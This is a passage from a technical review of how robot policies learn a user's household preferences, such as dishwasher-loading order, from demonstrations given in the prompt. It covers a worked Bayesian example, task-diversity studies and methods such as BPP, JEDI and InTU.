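Suppose people are loading cups, glasses and bowls. They pick their favourite of the remaining types with probability 0.9, and otherwise choose evenly among the others. Half of the training data comes from people who prefer cups, then glasses, then bowls, and half from people who prefer the reverse order. The prompt comes from a new user, who loads glasses, then cups, then bowls.

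Someone who prefers the order cups, glasses, bowls has a 0.05 probability of starting with glasses by mistake. The next pick, cups over bowls, has probability 0.9, and the last is forced. The whole prompt therefore has probability $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$. The table gives the same calculation for all six orders and the weights that follow from it.

| Preference | Probability of the prompt | Weight with two orders in training | Weight with all six |
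|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, cups, bowls | 0.81 | – | 0.81 |
| Glasses, bowls, cups | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |
| Cups, glasses, bowls | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Cups, bowls, glasses | 0.045 | – | 0.045 |
| Bowls, glasses, cups | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Bowls, cups, glasses | 0.005 | – | 0.005 |

With two orders in training, the policy picks glasses first with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. It picks cups first with probability 0.815, because it treats the user's habit as a slip by somebody who prefers cups first. With all six orders in training, it picks glasses first with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.815$. Over the whole run, it reproduces the demonstrated order 4% of the time with two training orders and 67% with six. People with that preference follow the order 81% of the time, because they sometimes slip.

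More demonstrations from the same user would make things worse. After two identical prompts, the weight on cups-glasses-bowls rises from 0.9 to 0.988. The probability of starting with cups rises to 0.89, while the probability of starting with glasses stays at 0.05.

Once dishes are in the racks, the policy also treats the scene as evidence of the user's preference. This is sound in the recordings, where a person placed the dishes, but not in a rollout, where the robot placed them. If the policy with two trained orders happens to start with bowls, its weight on bowls-glasses-cups rises from 0.1 to 0.67, although the user has done nothing new.

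### What a general rule costs

A network could also learn to load the types in the order shown, whatever that order is. In the example, such a network would treat all six orders as equally likely, even though only two occur in training. The average losses at the first pick, for prompts and actions from the two trained preferences, are as follows.

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 0.857 |
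| Follows the order shown, allowing for slips | 0.594 |
| Blends the two trained preferences | 0.473 |

The general rule achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement, and the remaining 0.12 comes from memorizing which two orders appear in training. Gradient descent will tend to lead to this memorization if training goes on long enough and the network has enough capacity. The gain from memorizing shrinks as training covers more orders, and it is zero when training covers all six.

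It also depends on whether people deviate from their preferences. If they never do and every prompt shows every type, both methods predict the training actions perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor either. The formula also doesn't define what the best policy would do with the new user's prompt, because no trained preference could have produced that prompt. The dishwasher task comes close to this case because Jain and colleagues' scripted expert is perfectly consistent. But many of the task's prompts lack some type of dish, so a planner can still lower its loss by remembering the seven trained preferences.

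### How many tasks does a transformer need before it stops memorising?

The dishwasher experiments don't compare the planner with the ideal blend. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared a transformer with the ideal blend in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough to calculate that blend. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The prompt contains examples $(x_j, y_j)$ with $y_j = w \cdot x_j$ plus noise, and the transformer has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The researchers drew $M$ hidden vectors at random, trained the transformer only on those, and tested it on new vectors. They generated new examples every time, so only the number of tasks limited the variety.

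The best predictor for the training data is again a blend. It estimates the hidden vector as

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_l\cdot x_j)^2\big)}\; w_i,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Each trained vector $w_i$ gets a weight according to how well it explains the prompt. The best predictor for all possible tasks is ridge regression, $\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ and $y$ collect the prompt's examples. No trained vector appears in it. It is the counterpart of loading dishes in whatever order the prompt shows.

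With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the blend, performing as well as possible on trained tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it began to beat the blend on new tasks, and with 32,768 it did about as well as ridge regression, though its training loss was higher than the blend's would have been. The researchers place the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), because more examples of the same tasks pushed the network towards the blend below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

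A lack of training time does not seem to explain why the network failed to memorise so many tasks. A smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, kept the same threshold when it was trained four times as long. With few tasks, the network first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it as it memorised, whereas with many tasks it kept moving closer. With many tasks, the network was also doing more than remembering them imprecisely, since it beat a version of the blend that spreads each trained vector into a cloud of the best possible width.

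Other changes moved the threshold:

- Doubling the length of the hidden vector roughly doubled the number of tasks needed, from $2^{14}$ at eight numbers to $2^{16}$ at 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.
- Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.
- Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorise more. Widening the larger network had no effect.

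Raventós and colleagues' result is good evidence that a network can do more than blend the tasks it was trained on, but their figure of 16,384 tasks doesn't carry over to dishwasher loading. Jain and colleagues' setting has only 10,080 possible preferences. An order of seven dish types also differs in kind from eight continuous numbers, and one demonstration of it contains about 30 related decisions.

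*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising across many variants of regression and of a problem about drawing balls from urns. Variety can also be measured by how much the tasks differ, not just by how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) took its training tasks from a cap around one pole of a sphere and tested on tasks near the opposite pole. The transformers generalised once the cap extended about 120° from its pole, well past the equator, and this angle didn't change with the dimension of the sphere. By analogy, a few dozen loading orders that begin with different items could be more useful than a thousand that all begin with cups.

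*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why variety helps. In its mathematical model, a network first learns the structure that tasks share and then, much faster, learns the parts that differ. In a kitchen, the shared structure might be that people finish one type of dish before starting the next. The network can also learn to handle tasks from regions where the training distribution has zero probability, and experiments with GPT-2-type transformers gave consistent results. However, these results are about abstract problems, in which the network doesn't have to act and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

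### A thousand drawings

Patel and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for robots. Their Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) divides the prompt into chunks, usually one per second. Each chunk contains one set of observations and all the robot's actions until the next chunk. An attention layer merges each chunk into a single vector. During a rollout, the current observation attends to the whole sequence of chunks. A diffusion model then produces the movements by removing noise from random numbers step by step. A longer demonstration gives more chunks, so BPP has no fixed bottleneck like the planner's 50 slots.

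In DrawAnything, the policy sees one demonstration of a drawing and must repeat it on a board rotated differently. A program generated the 2,000 training drawings from one to six parts, such as lines and curves, and a person drew the 50 test drawings. Error is measured by Chamfer distance, which is based on how far points in each drawing are from the nearest points in the other. LIBERO-Gen tests two kinds of household task in simulation. In one, the robot moves one of two identical bowls to one of nine places, with ten combinations held out. In the other, it does two steps in a row, such as opening a drawer and then moving a bottle, with ten sequences held out.

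| Test on unseen tasks | BPP's result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawings | Error 80.7% lower | A picture of the finished drawing |
| Simulated drawings | Error 32.3% lower | ICRT |
| Drawings with a real arm | Error 47.9% lower | A picture of the finished drawing |
| New combinations of bowl and place | Success 13.2% higher | An instruction in words |
| New two-step sequences | Success 10.7% higher | An instruction in words |
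| The same, with less practice on second steps | Success 20.8% higher | An instruction in words |

The last two rows differ in the training data. For the final row, Patel and colleagues removed the tasks in which the robot practised a second step alone, after somebody else had done the first. The prompt's advantage over language roughly doubled, so the prompt helped most when the test was furthest from training. Much of BPP's lead over ICRT comes from the diffusion model. Replacing it with the simpler output that ICRT uses raised BPP's error from 3.43 to 4.84 pixels, close to ICRT's 5.07.

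For a fixed number of demonstrations, training on a few recordings of many drawings gave better results on new drawings than training on many recordings of a few. The error kept falling until there were roughly 1,000 training drawings. Policies trained only on simple figures of up to three parts did badly on complex ones. On LIBERO-Gen, a few hundred tasks were enough for the prompt to help. The researchers attribute this to the smaller space of tasks, which combines a limited set of objects, places and steps.

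None of these tests measures whether the policy followed a preference. The Chamfer distance compares finished drawings, so a robot that drew the strokes in the opposite order could get a perfect score. In LIBERO-Gen, the held-out combinations and sequences are new goals made from familiar steps.

### When language did better

With only three training tasks, a policy prompted with a new demonstration of a task it had trained on did worse than a policy instructed in words. Patel and colleagues trained both policies to fold a sweater from the left, from the right or from the bottom up, using about 150 full demonstrations of each fold and about 1,000 further demonstrations of correcting errors.

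| Fold | Successes with language | Successes with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Right sleeve | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Bottom up | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

In 12 of its 16 failures, the prompted policy did all or part of the wrong fold. In some of these, it correctly grasped the bottom of the sweater with one arm but then folded a sleeve with the other. This failure is more basic than the one in the cups-and-glasses example, because BPP didn't always recognise the three folds it was trained on, which an ideal blend would have done easily.

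The researchers suggest that a demonstration contains too much irrelevant detail when there are so few tasks. Three sentences are easy to tell apart, but three groups of recordings also differ in length, in how the sweater lies and perhaps in the background, and the policy can associate the wrong fold with one of these features. A system that learns household habits from only a few people could have the same problem.

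### What rule did the policy learn?

Patel and colleagues inspected which parts of the prompt BPP attended to on unseen tasks. While drawing, it attended to the part of the demonstration that matched its own progress. When the researchers erased the last three seconds of drawing, its attention jumped from the twelfth chunk back to the eighth, which matched what remained of the drawing, and then moved forward again. On LIBERO-Gen, its attention moved in larger jumps, to the next object or destination.

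So the policy seems to have learned a general rule for finding the moment in the prompt that resembles the current situation and doing what came next, adjusted for the new position. The rule doesn't depend on any particular drawing, which would explain why it works on new ones.

But this requires the prompt and the situation to have matching moments. These benchmarks keep the same objects and scene and change only the objects' positions. Dishwasher sessions don't match step by step, so the policy there needs a more abstract rule, such as "cups before glasses", and training on a thousand drawings doesn't teach it that kind of abstraction.

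In the simulated drawing tasks, changing what the prompt contained gave results that fit the look-up explanation. BPP needed the images, which it uses to track where it is in the demonstration. Removing the actions or providing fewer than one image per second made it less accurate. Moderate flaws in the demonstration did less harm. Slowing it by a quarter raised the error by 5.9%, shakiness raised it by 7.4%, and adding three pauses raised it by 24%.

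The way training demonstrations are grouped also limits what the prompt can control. Patel and colleagues note that if people grasp an object in two ways, the recordings must be split into two groups before the policy will copy the grasp in the prompt. In the drawing data, demonstrations of the same figure varied in speed, so the policy learned to ignore speed. Adding more figures wouldn't change that. To follow preferences, a policy needs training data that varies in how people do a task, with labels that separate those ways.

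### Reports from two companies

Two robotics companies have reported similar abilities at a much larger scale, each in its own tests. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) describes a model that can perform new tasks after one example of each, without any weight update. The company calls the tasks simple and short. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Generalist AI suspects the ability comes from repetition in its data, as in language models, or from the repeated cycles of physical work, which the model may have learned to detect and continue.

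Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026) makes stronger claims. It describes a robot that receives a video of a task and carries it out, including unseen tasks that last up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or making pancakes. The company trained video-prompted and language-conditioned versions on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. On seen tasks, the language version led 53% to 43% at 1,000 hours, but the prompted version overtook it with more data. On unseen tasks at 100,000 hours, the prompted version reached 66% and the language version 9%.

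The result at 1,000 hours fits the laundry experiment, and Skild AI explains it in much the same way, saying that a prompted model can overfit to detailed input when it has little data. But the figures are success rates per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If steps failed independently and nobody intervened, a robot with a 66% success rate on each step would complete a ten-step task in under 2% of runs. Skild AI credits both variety and scale, but its comparison can't separate the two because the company varied the hours of data, not the number of tasks.

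Skild AI also argues that words leave room for many ways of doing a task, while a demonstration specifies one. This supports using demonstrations to convey preferences, but the company reports no measure of whether the robot kept to the demonstrated way. Some of its examples suggest that it doesn't always do so. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot did the step cleanly. The company says the model treats the prompt as "a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce". This is useful when the demonstrator makes mistakes, but a robot that corrects them might also correct a habit that the user wants it to copy.

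### Why did the dishwasher results level off at four preferences?

The Transformer Task Planner did about as well on unseen preferences when trained on four preferences as when trained on seven. But Patel and colleagues needed hundreds of tasks or more, and Raventós and colleagues needed thousands. Several explanations can reconcile these results.

Jain and colleagues' explanation is that four to seven preferences are enough for the kinds in their benchmark. This is more plausible than the count alone suggests, because a few preferences already contain most of the relevant differences. If the preferences were random, each type of dish would go in the same rack in all four training preferences with probability 0.14, so on average about one of the seven types would never change racks. About 2.6 of the 21 pairs of types would always appear in the same order. With seven preferences, the averages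 fall to 0.16 types and 0.33 pairs. A planner that learned how each type can vary could combine those variations into new preferences, much as BPP combined familiar steps on LIBERO-Gen, and would have little left to learn after the fourth preference.

The opposite explanation is that the planner had too little variety to learn any general rule, so the level stretch is the bottom of the curve, not the top. In the regression experiments, a network trained on a few dozen tasks behaves like the blend, and extra tasks help only when one of them resembles the test task. Patel and colleagues likewise found that adaptation to new drawings appeared only at high diversity. Both studies cover many doublings, while going from four preferences to seven is less than one. By the earlier calculation, a planner that always follows the nearest trained preference would hardly improve between four and seven.

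Whichever explanation is right, execution mistakes could also hide an improvement, because they keep the planner's score low even on trained preferences.

The planner's average score on unseen preferences is only mild evidence that it learned a general rule rather than following the nearest trained preference. If it follows the nearest one, its score should drop as a new user's preference gets further from all seven trained ones, whereas distance should matter much less if it takes the order from the prompt. Jain and colleagues could check this on their existing runs by reporting the five scores separately.

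A larger experiment could spread the same 700 recordings over 7, 70 and 350 preferences, which would take little work because a script produces the recordings. It would have to score loading order, because the packing score alone could make memorisation look like generalisation. There are only 35 ways to divide the types between the racks, so with 70 random training preferences, a planner that perfectly followed the nearest one would already average about 0.96 on packing. Exact matches on order would still be rare, since 70 preferences are only 0.7% of the 10,080 possible.

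## When does the policy ignore or misread its prompt?

A policy trained on plenty of variety can still respond wrongly to a particular prompt. In the laundry test, for example, a policy often got a fold wrong even though it had trained on all three folds. Sometimes the policy has learned to act on the scene alone. In other cases, the demonstration lacks information the policy needs, or a different demonstration would have helped more.

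### Acting on habit

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that build on large pretrained models and take camera images and a written instruction as input. *RA-VLA* (Jang, Jeon et al., 2026) found that these policies often repeat familiar behaviour even when they receive demonstrations of a new task. One robot received a demonstration of stacking a small box on a large one but picked up a piece of trash instead.

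Jang and colleagues trace the policy's failure to use its prompt to behaviour cloning. In training, the current scene is usually enough to predict the expert's next action, so the policy can reach a low loss without learning to use the prompt. The dishwasher-loading task has the same problem, because the policy can often predict the next action from a half-loaded rack.

Their own policy keeps a few demonstrations of the new task, cut into segments of 16 actions, and looks up the segment that best fits the current scene. During training, the network makes each prediction twice, once with the relevant segment and once with a random one. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{irrel}}$ are the two squared errors, the adherence loss is

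$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adhere}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (\mathcal{L}_{\text{irrel}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}})\big),$$

and the network minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adhere}}$, with $m = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. A policy that ignores its context has the same error both times and pays the full penalty of 0.01. If the errors are 0.020 with the relevant segment and 0.023 with the random one, the penalty is 0.007. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.01.

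The researchers tested the policy on tasks from a group left out of training, with three demonstrations per task. They also replaced the relevant segment with random context and measured how much the predicted action changed, relative to its size.

| On LIBERO-Goal | Change in the action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adherence loss | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| With the adherence loss | 36.4% | 53.2% |

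The success rate is better evidence than the adherence loss, because the network can also lower that loss by doing worse with random context, which would make its actions more sensitive to the prompt without improving them. Over four groups of tasks, the full system averaged 38.5% success, against 20.9% for the best alternative with the same look-up method. Jang and colleagues note that the full system's rate is still low compared with performance on trained tasks, and that the results depend heavily on the training settings.

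A random segment is probably too easy a comparison for learning preferences. It will usually show a different task or stage, so the network can achieve a low loss by recognising what the robot is doing and ignoring how it does it. To learn a loading order, the network would need to compare the user's demonstration with one from somebody who loads the same dishes in a different order.

### Which comparisons teach a policy to follow the order?

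Liang and colleagues tested this difference directly. Their JEDI policy learns to predict the next keyframe of its own run from the current scene and the compressed prompt. Most of that keyframe is predictable from the scene alone, so they add a penalty much like the adherence loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{\mathcal{C}' \in \mathcal{N}} \max\big(0,\; m + \text{err}(\mathcal{C}) - \text{err}(\mathcal{C}')\big).$$

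Here $\text{err}(\mathcal{C})$ is the prediction error with the correct prompt, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of wrong prompts, or negatives. A task negative shows another task in the same scene. A process negative shows the same task done another way, for example with the objects in the opposite order. The full loss is the action loss plus the prediction loss plus 0.1 times this penalty. The table shows the results of adding each part in turn.

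| Training losses | Success with instructions | Follows the demonstrated goal | Follows the demonstrated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action loss only | 64.2% | 34.1% | 52.2% |
| With keyframe prediction | 78.1% | 46.3% | 56.2% |
| With task negatives as well | 76.6% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| With process negatives as well | 80.2% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

Keyframe prediction raised success by 14 points but hardly changed how often the policy followed the demonstrated order. Task negatives taught the policy to follow the goal, but it still matched the order at a rate near the 50% expected by chance. Only process negatives changed that rate substantially. A policy can therefore achieve the goal shown in a demonstration while largely ignoring how the demonstrator achieved it.

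Process negatives need labels for the ways of doing a task, so it matters whether they also help with unlabeled habits. Some of the training data also varied in grasp height. With negatives for order only, the policy matched the demonstrated height in 70.5% of runs, compared with 63.9% without any process negatives. With negatives for height only, it followed the demonstrated order in 62.4% of runs, compared with 57.4% without any. The benefit seems to extend to the unlabeled habit, but only a little. Both habits varied in training, and the prompt always matched the situation, so these results don't show whether the policy can follow a new kind of preference.

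Liang and colleagues normally remove the written instruction from half of the training examples, and they also tested training without this step. Success with eight demonstrations fell only from 80.2% to 78.2%, but the policy followed a demonstrated goal in 45.1% of runs instead of 74.9%. It had learned to get the goal from the written instructions. The step may matter less for loading order, because their usual instructions don't reveal the order.

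During training, the prompt also included one to four distractors, which are demonstrations of other tasks, with probability 0.2. At test time, adding 16 distractors to eight relevant demonstrations lowered the policy's success from 80.2% to 76.1%. A version trained without distractors fell from 80.6% to 74.4%, so training with them helped only a little. A version trained with distractors but only the action loss fell from 64.2% to 42.8%, so most of the robustness seems to come from the other losses.

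Researchers intend some departures from the prompt. For example, when an instruction stated one order and eight demonstrations showed the opposite, JEDI completed the task in the instructed order in 78.8% of 80 runs.

### When the prompt leaves the preference open

Suppose the earlier dishwasher prompt, which has no large plates, shows three types of dish in the top rack and three in the bottom, and the robot now has large plates to load. If every preference puts three types on top and four below, as the count of 10,080 suggests, the large plates must go in the bottom rack. But they could be loaded before, after or between the other three types there, so four preferences still fit the prompt. No loss function can help, because nothing in the recording distinguishes the four.

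The packing score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the large plates could still end up in the correct rack. A user whose habits don't follow the split would be worse off, since the prompt wouldn't even show which rack to use.

More demonstrations can fill such gaps quickly. If each session has seven random dishes and the rack takes four types, about half of single sessions lack at least one type. Two sessions together lack a type only 7% of the time, and three sessions 1% of the time.

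Sessions that together include every type of dish don't always establish the full order. If one session shows small plates before large plates and another shows small plates before big bowls, the order of large plates and big bowls is still unknown. If the second session had shown big bowls before small plates, the policy could have inferred that big bowls also come before large plates. A single session with at least one dish of every type avoids the problem, so a user who can choose what to record should start with one.

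The measured effect of extra demonstrations is mixed:

- Jang and colleagues found that success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 48.2% with one stored demonstration to 55.2% with four.
- On a real robot, Liang and colleagues raised success on new tasks from 15 of 25 runs to 21 of 25 by giving eight videos of human hands instead of one.
- In simulation without instructions, however, their policy followed the demonstrated goal in 74.9% of runs with one demonstration and only 61.2% with 16.

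In these tests, one demonstration already showed the whole task, so the extra demonstrations mostly added new layouts. The tests don't measure how much a second session helps when the first has no large plates.

Extra demonstrations can also conflict. Liang and colleagues mixed demonstrations of both orders in some collections and gave the policy eight of them. When the eight were chosen at random, the robot put both objects away in 48% of runs. Choosing the demonstrations that best predicted the others raised this to 55%, and also updating the choice during the run to fit what the robot had already done raised it to 62%. Updating helps the robot finish what it started but, as the researchers note, cannot correct a wrong first choice.

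### Drawing the demonstrator's path

A policy can misread a prompt even when the prompt contains the answer. An arm moving towards two toys that stand close together could be reaching for either one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that policies struggle in cluttered scenes because the same actions can fit several goals. They address this by adding five points to each moment of the prompt. The points trace the gripper's path from that moment to the end of the recording, so even at the start they show which toy the arm will reach and where it will take it.

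To test whether the lines in the prompt mattered, a version of the policy was trained to draw lines for its own run but was given a demonstration without lines. On the real robot, its success rate was 20 percentage points lower than the full system's for poking and 19 points lower for picking and placing.

In simulation, the policy did best when it kept the lines in the prompt but did not draw its own, with 54.1% success against 33.3%. The researchers suggest that the simulation had too little variety for the policy to learn to draw reliable lines, and that errors in those lines then led to errors in its actions.

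For a preference, such a line could show early on that the demonstrator will go to the cups before the glasses. Five points are too few for a 30-step dishwasher session, but Nguyen and colleagues say that longer tasks could use more. The lines can't fill a gap in the recording, because they come from the demonstrator's movements. If a session has no large plates, for example, no line leads to one.

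### Choosing the wrong demonstration

A common way to choose among several demonstrations is to give the robot those that look most like the current scene. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these are the ones that help, using a robot policy with fixed weights and 20 demonstrations for each task. To measure each demonstration's utility, the researchers ran the policy ten times with each of 60 random sets of five demonstrations and estimated how much including that demonstration raised the success rate.

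On the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack, the demonstration ranked first by similarity was 19th of 20 by utility, but the ranks of single demonstrations are unreliable. When the researchers estimated utility separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. Better evidence comes from 19 tasks and starting positions that they hadn't used to measure utility.

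| The five demonstrations available to the policy | Success in 760 runs |
|---|---|
| Highest utility | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest utility | 43.8% |

Choosing demonstrations by similarity was no better than choosing them at random, but this doesn't hold for every policy. Liang and colleagues gave their policy eight demonstrations from collections with varied layouts. Its success rate was 55.1% with a random choice, 66.0% with the better of two similarity methods, and 74.0% when they chose the demonstrations whose compressed form best predicted what happened in the others.

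None of these methods would reliably find a particular user's preference. Choosing demonstrations by similarity fails when the scenes match. When Li and colleagues mixed demonstrations of two tasks that share a scene, only about half of the five most similar ones belonged to the right task. Demonstrations from two people who use the same dishwasher would probably be confused in the same way. Choosing by prediction assumes that most of the collection shows the desired behaviour, so it could discard demonstrations of one family member's habits as distractors.

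Choosing by utility has a different problem. Because utility counts completed tasks, the highest-utility demonstrations in a collection from several people may come from whoever loads the dishwasher in the way that is easiest for the robot. This method also takes 600 practice runs per task. Trying ten random sets ten times each gave about two thirds of the benefit, but 100 practice loads is still a lot before a robot can follow a new user. It would be safer to restrict the choice to that user's own demonstrations, and then prefer complete ones.

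### Which part to show, and when

Even a well-chosen demonstration may contain too much to process at once. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controlled by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model plans the task and calls tools, including a trained grasping policy. It can consult one demonstration at four levels of detail: 16 keyframes, a written list of phases, an index of moments such as grasps and releases, and clips of up to 20 frames. It reads the first three before planning and opens a clip when a step needs one.

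The researchers compared this with simpler ways of showing the same demonstration on the longest tasks in their benchmark.

| What the model receives | Success with changed instructions | Success with swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes from earlier runs | 85% | 72% |
| Notes and keyframes | 86% | 74% |
| Notes and the whole video | 84% | 66% |
| Notes and all four levels | 90% | 84% |

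The model performed worse with the whole video than with no video. Each figure in the last row comes from 50 runs, so a single run changes it by two points, which makes the gain with swapped positions more convincing than the one with changed instructions. In one run, the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot. The model then opened the clip of the demonstrator grasping the pot by its handle and tried again that way. Bao and colleagues read the model's messages before 100 of these look-ups and found that 68 came after something had gone wrong. Looking again did not always help, since failed runs averaged 21.2 clip views, compared with 4.3 in successful ones.

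For household habits, this suggests showing the robot the loading order while it plans, and how to grip a glass just before it picks one up. The experiment measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether the robot would keep to either habit.

Bao and colleagues also report that *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, a 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra by Zhang and colleagues, found no aggregate gain from one demonstration when a language model acted directly as the policy. This average can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. It also doesn't show whether the model ignored the demonstrations or understood them but couldn't carry out the movements.

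### Controls that tell these failures apart

A success rate alone can't distinguish these failures, but changes to the prompt can, including the controls missing from the dishwasher study.

Testing a policy without its prompt gives a baseline, which can differ a lot between groups of tasks. Liang and colleagues report that π0, the robot model their model builds on, succeeded in 52.8% of runs on one group of tasks with neither a demonstration nor an instruction, but in only 9.1% on another. A prompted policy that scores 60% would be slightly above the baseline on the first group and far above it on the second. If the policy was never trained with an empty prompt, a drop in the score is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar input may cause errors.

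Swapping in another person's prompt is a more specific test, but only if that prompt shows the same task. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, using another task's demonstrations lowered success on trained tasks from 87.9% to 1.7%. This shows that the policy used its context, but not that it would respond to a different loading order. JEDI with only task negatives would pass this kind of test but fail one on order.

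Each run also needs two scores, one for each person's preference. A switch to the second person's preference shows that the robot is using the new prompt, whereas if it only stops following the first person's, the prompt may have just disrupted its behavior. If the two people fill the racks identically but in opposite orders, the robot should fill a different rack first and get the same packing score.

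This control only works if the policy can do the task. Li and colleagues tested another published version of their policy, which succeeded in four of 40 runs with the right demonstrations and four with the wrong ones, from the same four starting positions. The policy may have ignored its prompt, or it may have been unable to do the task in the other 36 runs.

To test how the policy handles an incomplete prompt, researchers could take a session with every type of dish and delete the large plates and the steps that move them, while leaving large plates in the robot's own scene. In the simulator, this only requires editing lists of objects and renumbering the steps. Researchers would need to score the large plates separately from the other dishes. If the robot still handles the other dishes correctly but loads the large plates in the order most common in training, it is using the prompt for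 the dishes shown and defaulting to its training for the missing type. If it also starts misplacing the cups, it probably matched the whole prompt to a user from training instead of working out the order one type at a time.

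## Is it better to state the inferred preference in words first?

None of the prompted policies described so far states which preference it has inferred. A robot could instead write the preference as a rule, such as "wash fruit before eating", and then plan from that rule. The user could read the rule and correct it before the robot acts.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, test this approach with a method called InTU. A language model receives the demonstrations $C$, an instruction $I$ that leaves details open, and the current scene $E$. It then computes

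$$\hat S = \arg\max_S P(S \mid C, I, E), \qquad \hat A = \arg\max_A P(A \mid I, \hat S, E).$$

The model first chooses the most probable preference $\hat S$, stated in words, and then the most probable sequence of actions $\hat A$ given that preference. The second step does not use the demonstrations, so they can influence the plan only through the stated preference.

The rule is a much narrower bottleneck than the 50 slots of the Transformer Task Planner. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a person puts oranges, apples, bananas and strawberries on the bed, a DVD and a pen on the table, and a textbook on the bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a banana and a pencil. The benchmark calls the preference "Put fruit on the bed", which covers the grape and the banana but not the pencil. The researchers say that the pencil should ideally go on the table, like the pen. GPT-4.1 left it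 where it was, and the smaller Llama 3 8B put it on the bed with the fruit. A planner that still had the demonstrations could see where the pen went and put the pencil there too.

| | Rule in words | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Anything with a name, including exceptions | Whatever helped to predict actions in training, including amounts and movements without a name |
| Can the user read it? | Yes | Not directly |
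| How can the user correct it? | By editing the sentence | By recording another demonstration |
| What gives it meaning? | The language model's training on text | Training on demonstrations |

Dishwasher-loading preferences are easy to state in words. Each of the 10,080 fits in a sentence that names the first rack and lists the dish types in order. A written rule would also make an incomplete demonstration easy to spot. If the demonstration contained no large plates, the sentence would list six dish types instead of seven, and the robot could ask about the missing one.

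### Rules from a few examples

Language models could already turn examples into household rules in 2023. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) starts from a few placements that the user types in, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then uses the summary to place new items such as navy socks. On 96 test scenarios, with two examples for each storage place, it chose the right place for 91.2% of the new objects. A real robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

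NeatNet needed arrangements from 67 people before it could represent a new person's preference as a vector. Wu and colleagues collected no preference data for training, because a language model can already classify navy as a dark colour. The summary also gives the robot's image classifier a short list of categories, so it only has to tell light clothes from dark ones. But the user describes the placements in text, so the system doesn't have to extract a preference from recorded behaviour. The rules also cover where objects go and how to handle them, not the order of the steps in a job.

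*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. For example, a person steers a robot straight to the bin when a shirt lies on the floor but takes it around a drill. The system gives a language model descriptions of the two starting scenes and tells it that the behaviour changed, but not how. The model proposes preferences that could explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are too even, the system asks the person.

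After training on these demonstrations, the robot also avoided a laptop, although none of the demonstrations included one. In a study with 12 participants, asking worked better than guessing for personal preferences such as a favourite food. Peng and colleagues train a policy on the demonstrations, so their method doesn't adapt in context. Their rule for when to ask could still help a prompted robot, since it requires only a list of possible preferences, stated in words, with a probability for each.

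Words can also describe the features of a preference while a trained model learns how much each feature matters. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a vision-language model rates the physical and mental demands of tasks, and a classifier learns from these ratings which tasks a user prefers to hand to the robot.

### How the benchmark works

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference-based Planning in a home simulator with 50 scenes. It contains 290 preferences at three levels:

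- 75 action-level preferences concern the details of one step, such as how full to fill a glass.
- 135 option-level preferences mostly concern where things go, such as fruit in the fridge or on the table.
- 80 sequence-level preferences concern the order of jobs, such as washing before cooking.

Each of the 5,000 test queries has three unlabelled demonstrations and an incomplete instruction for a new scene. The demonstrations cover several tasks and scenes and may show several habits, so the model must infer which habit matters for the instruction. As in the dishwasher simulator, the preferences are scripted.

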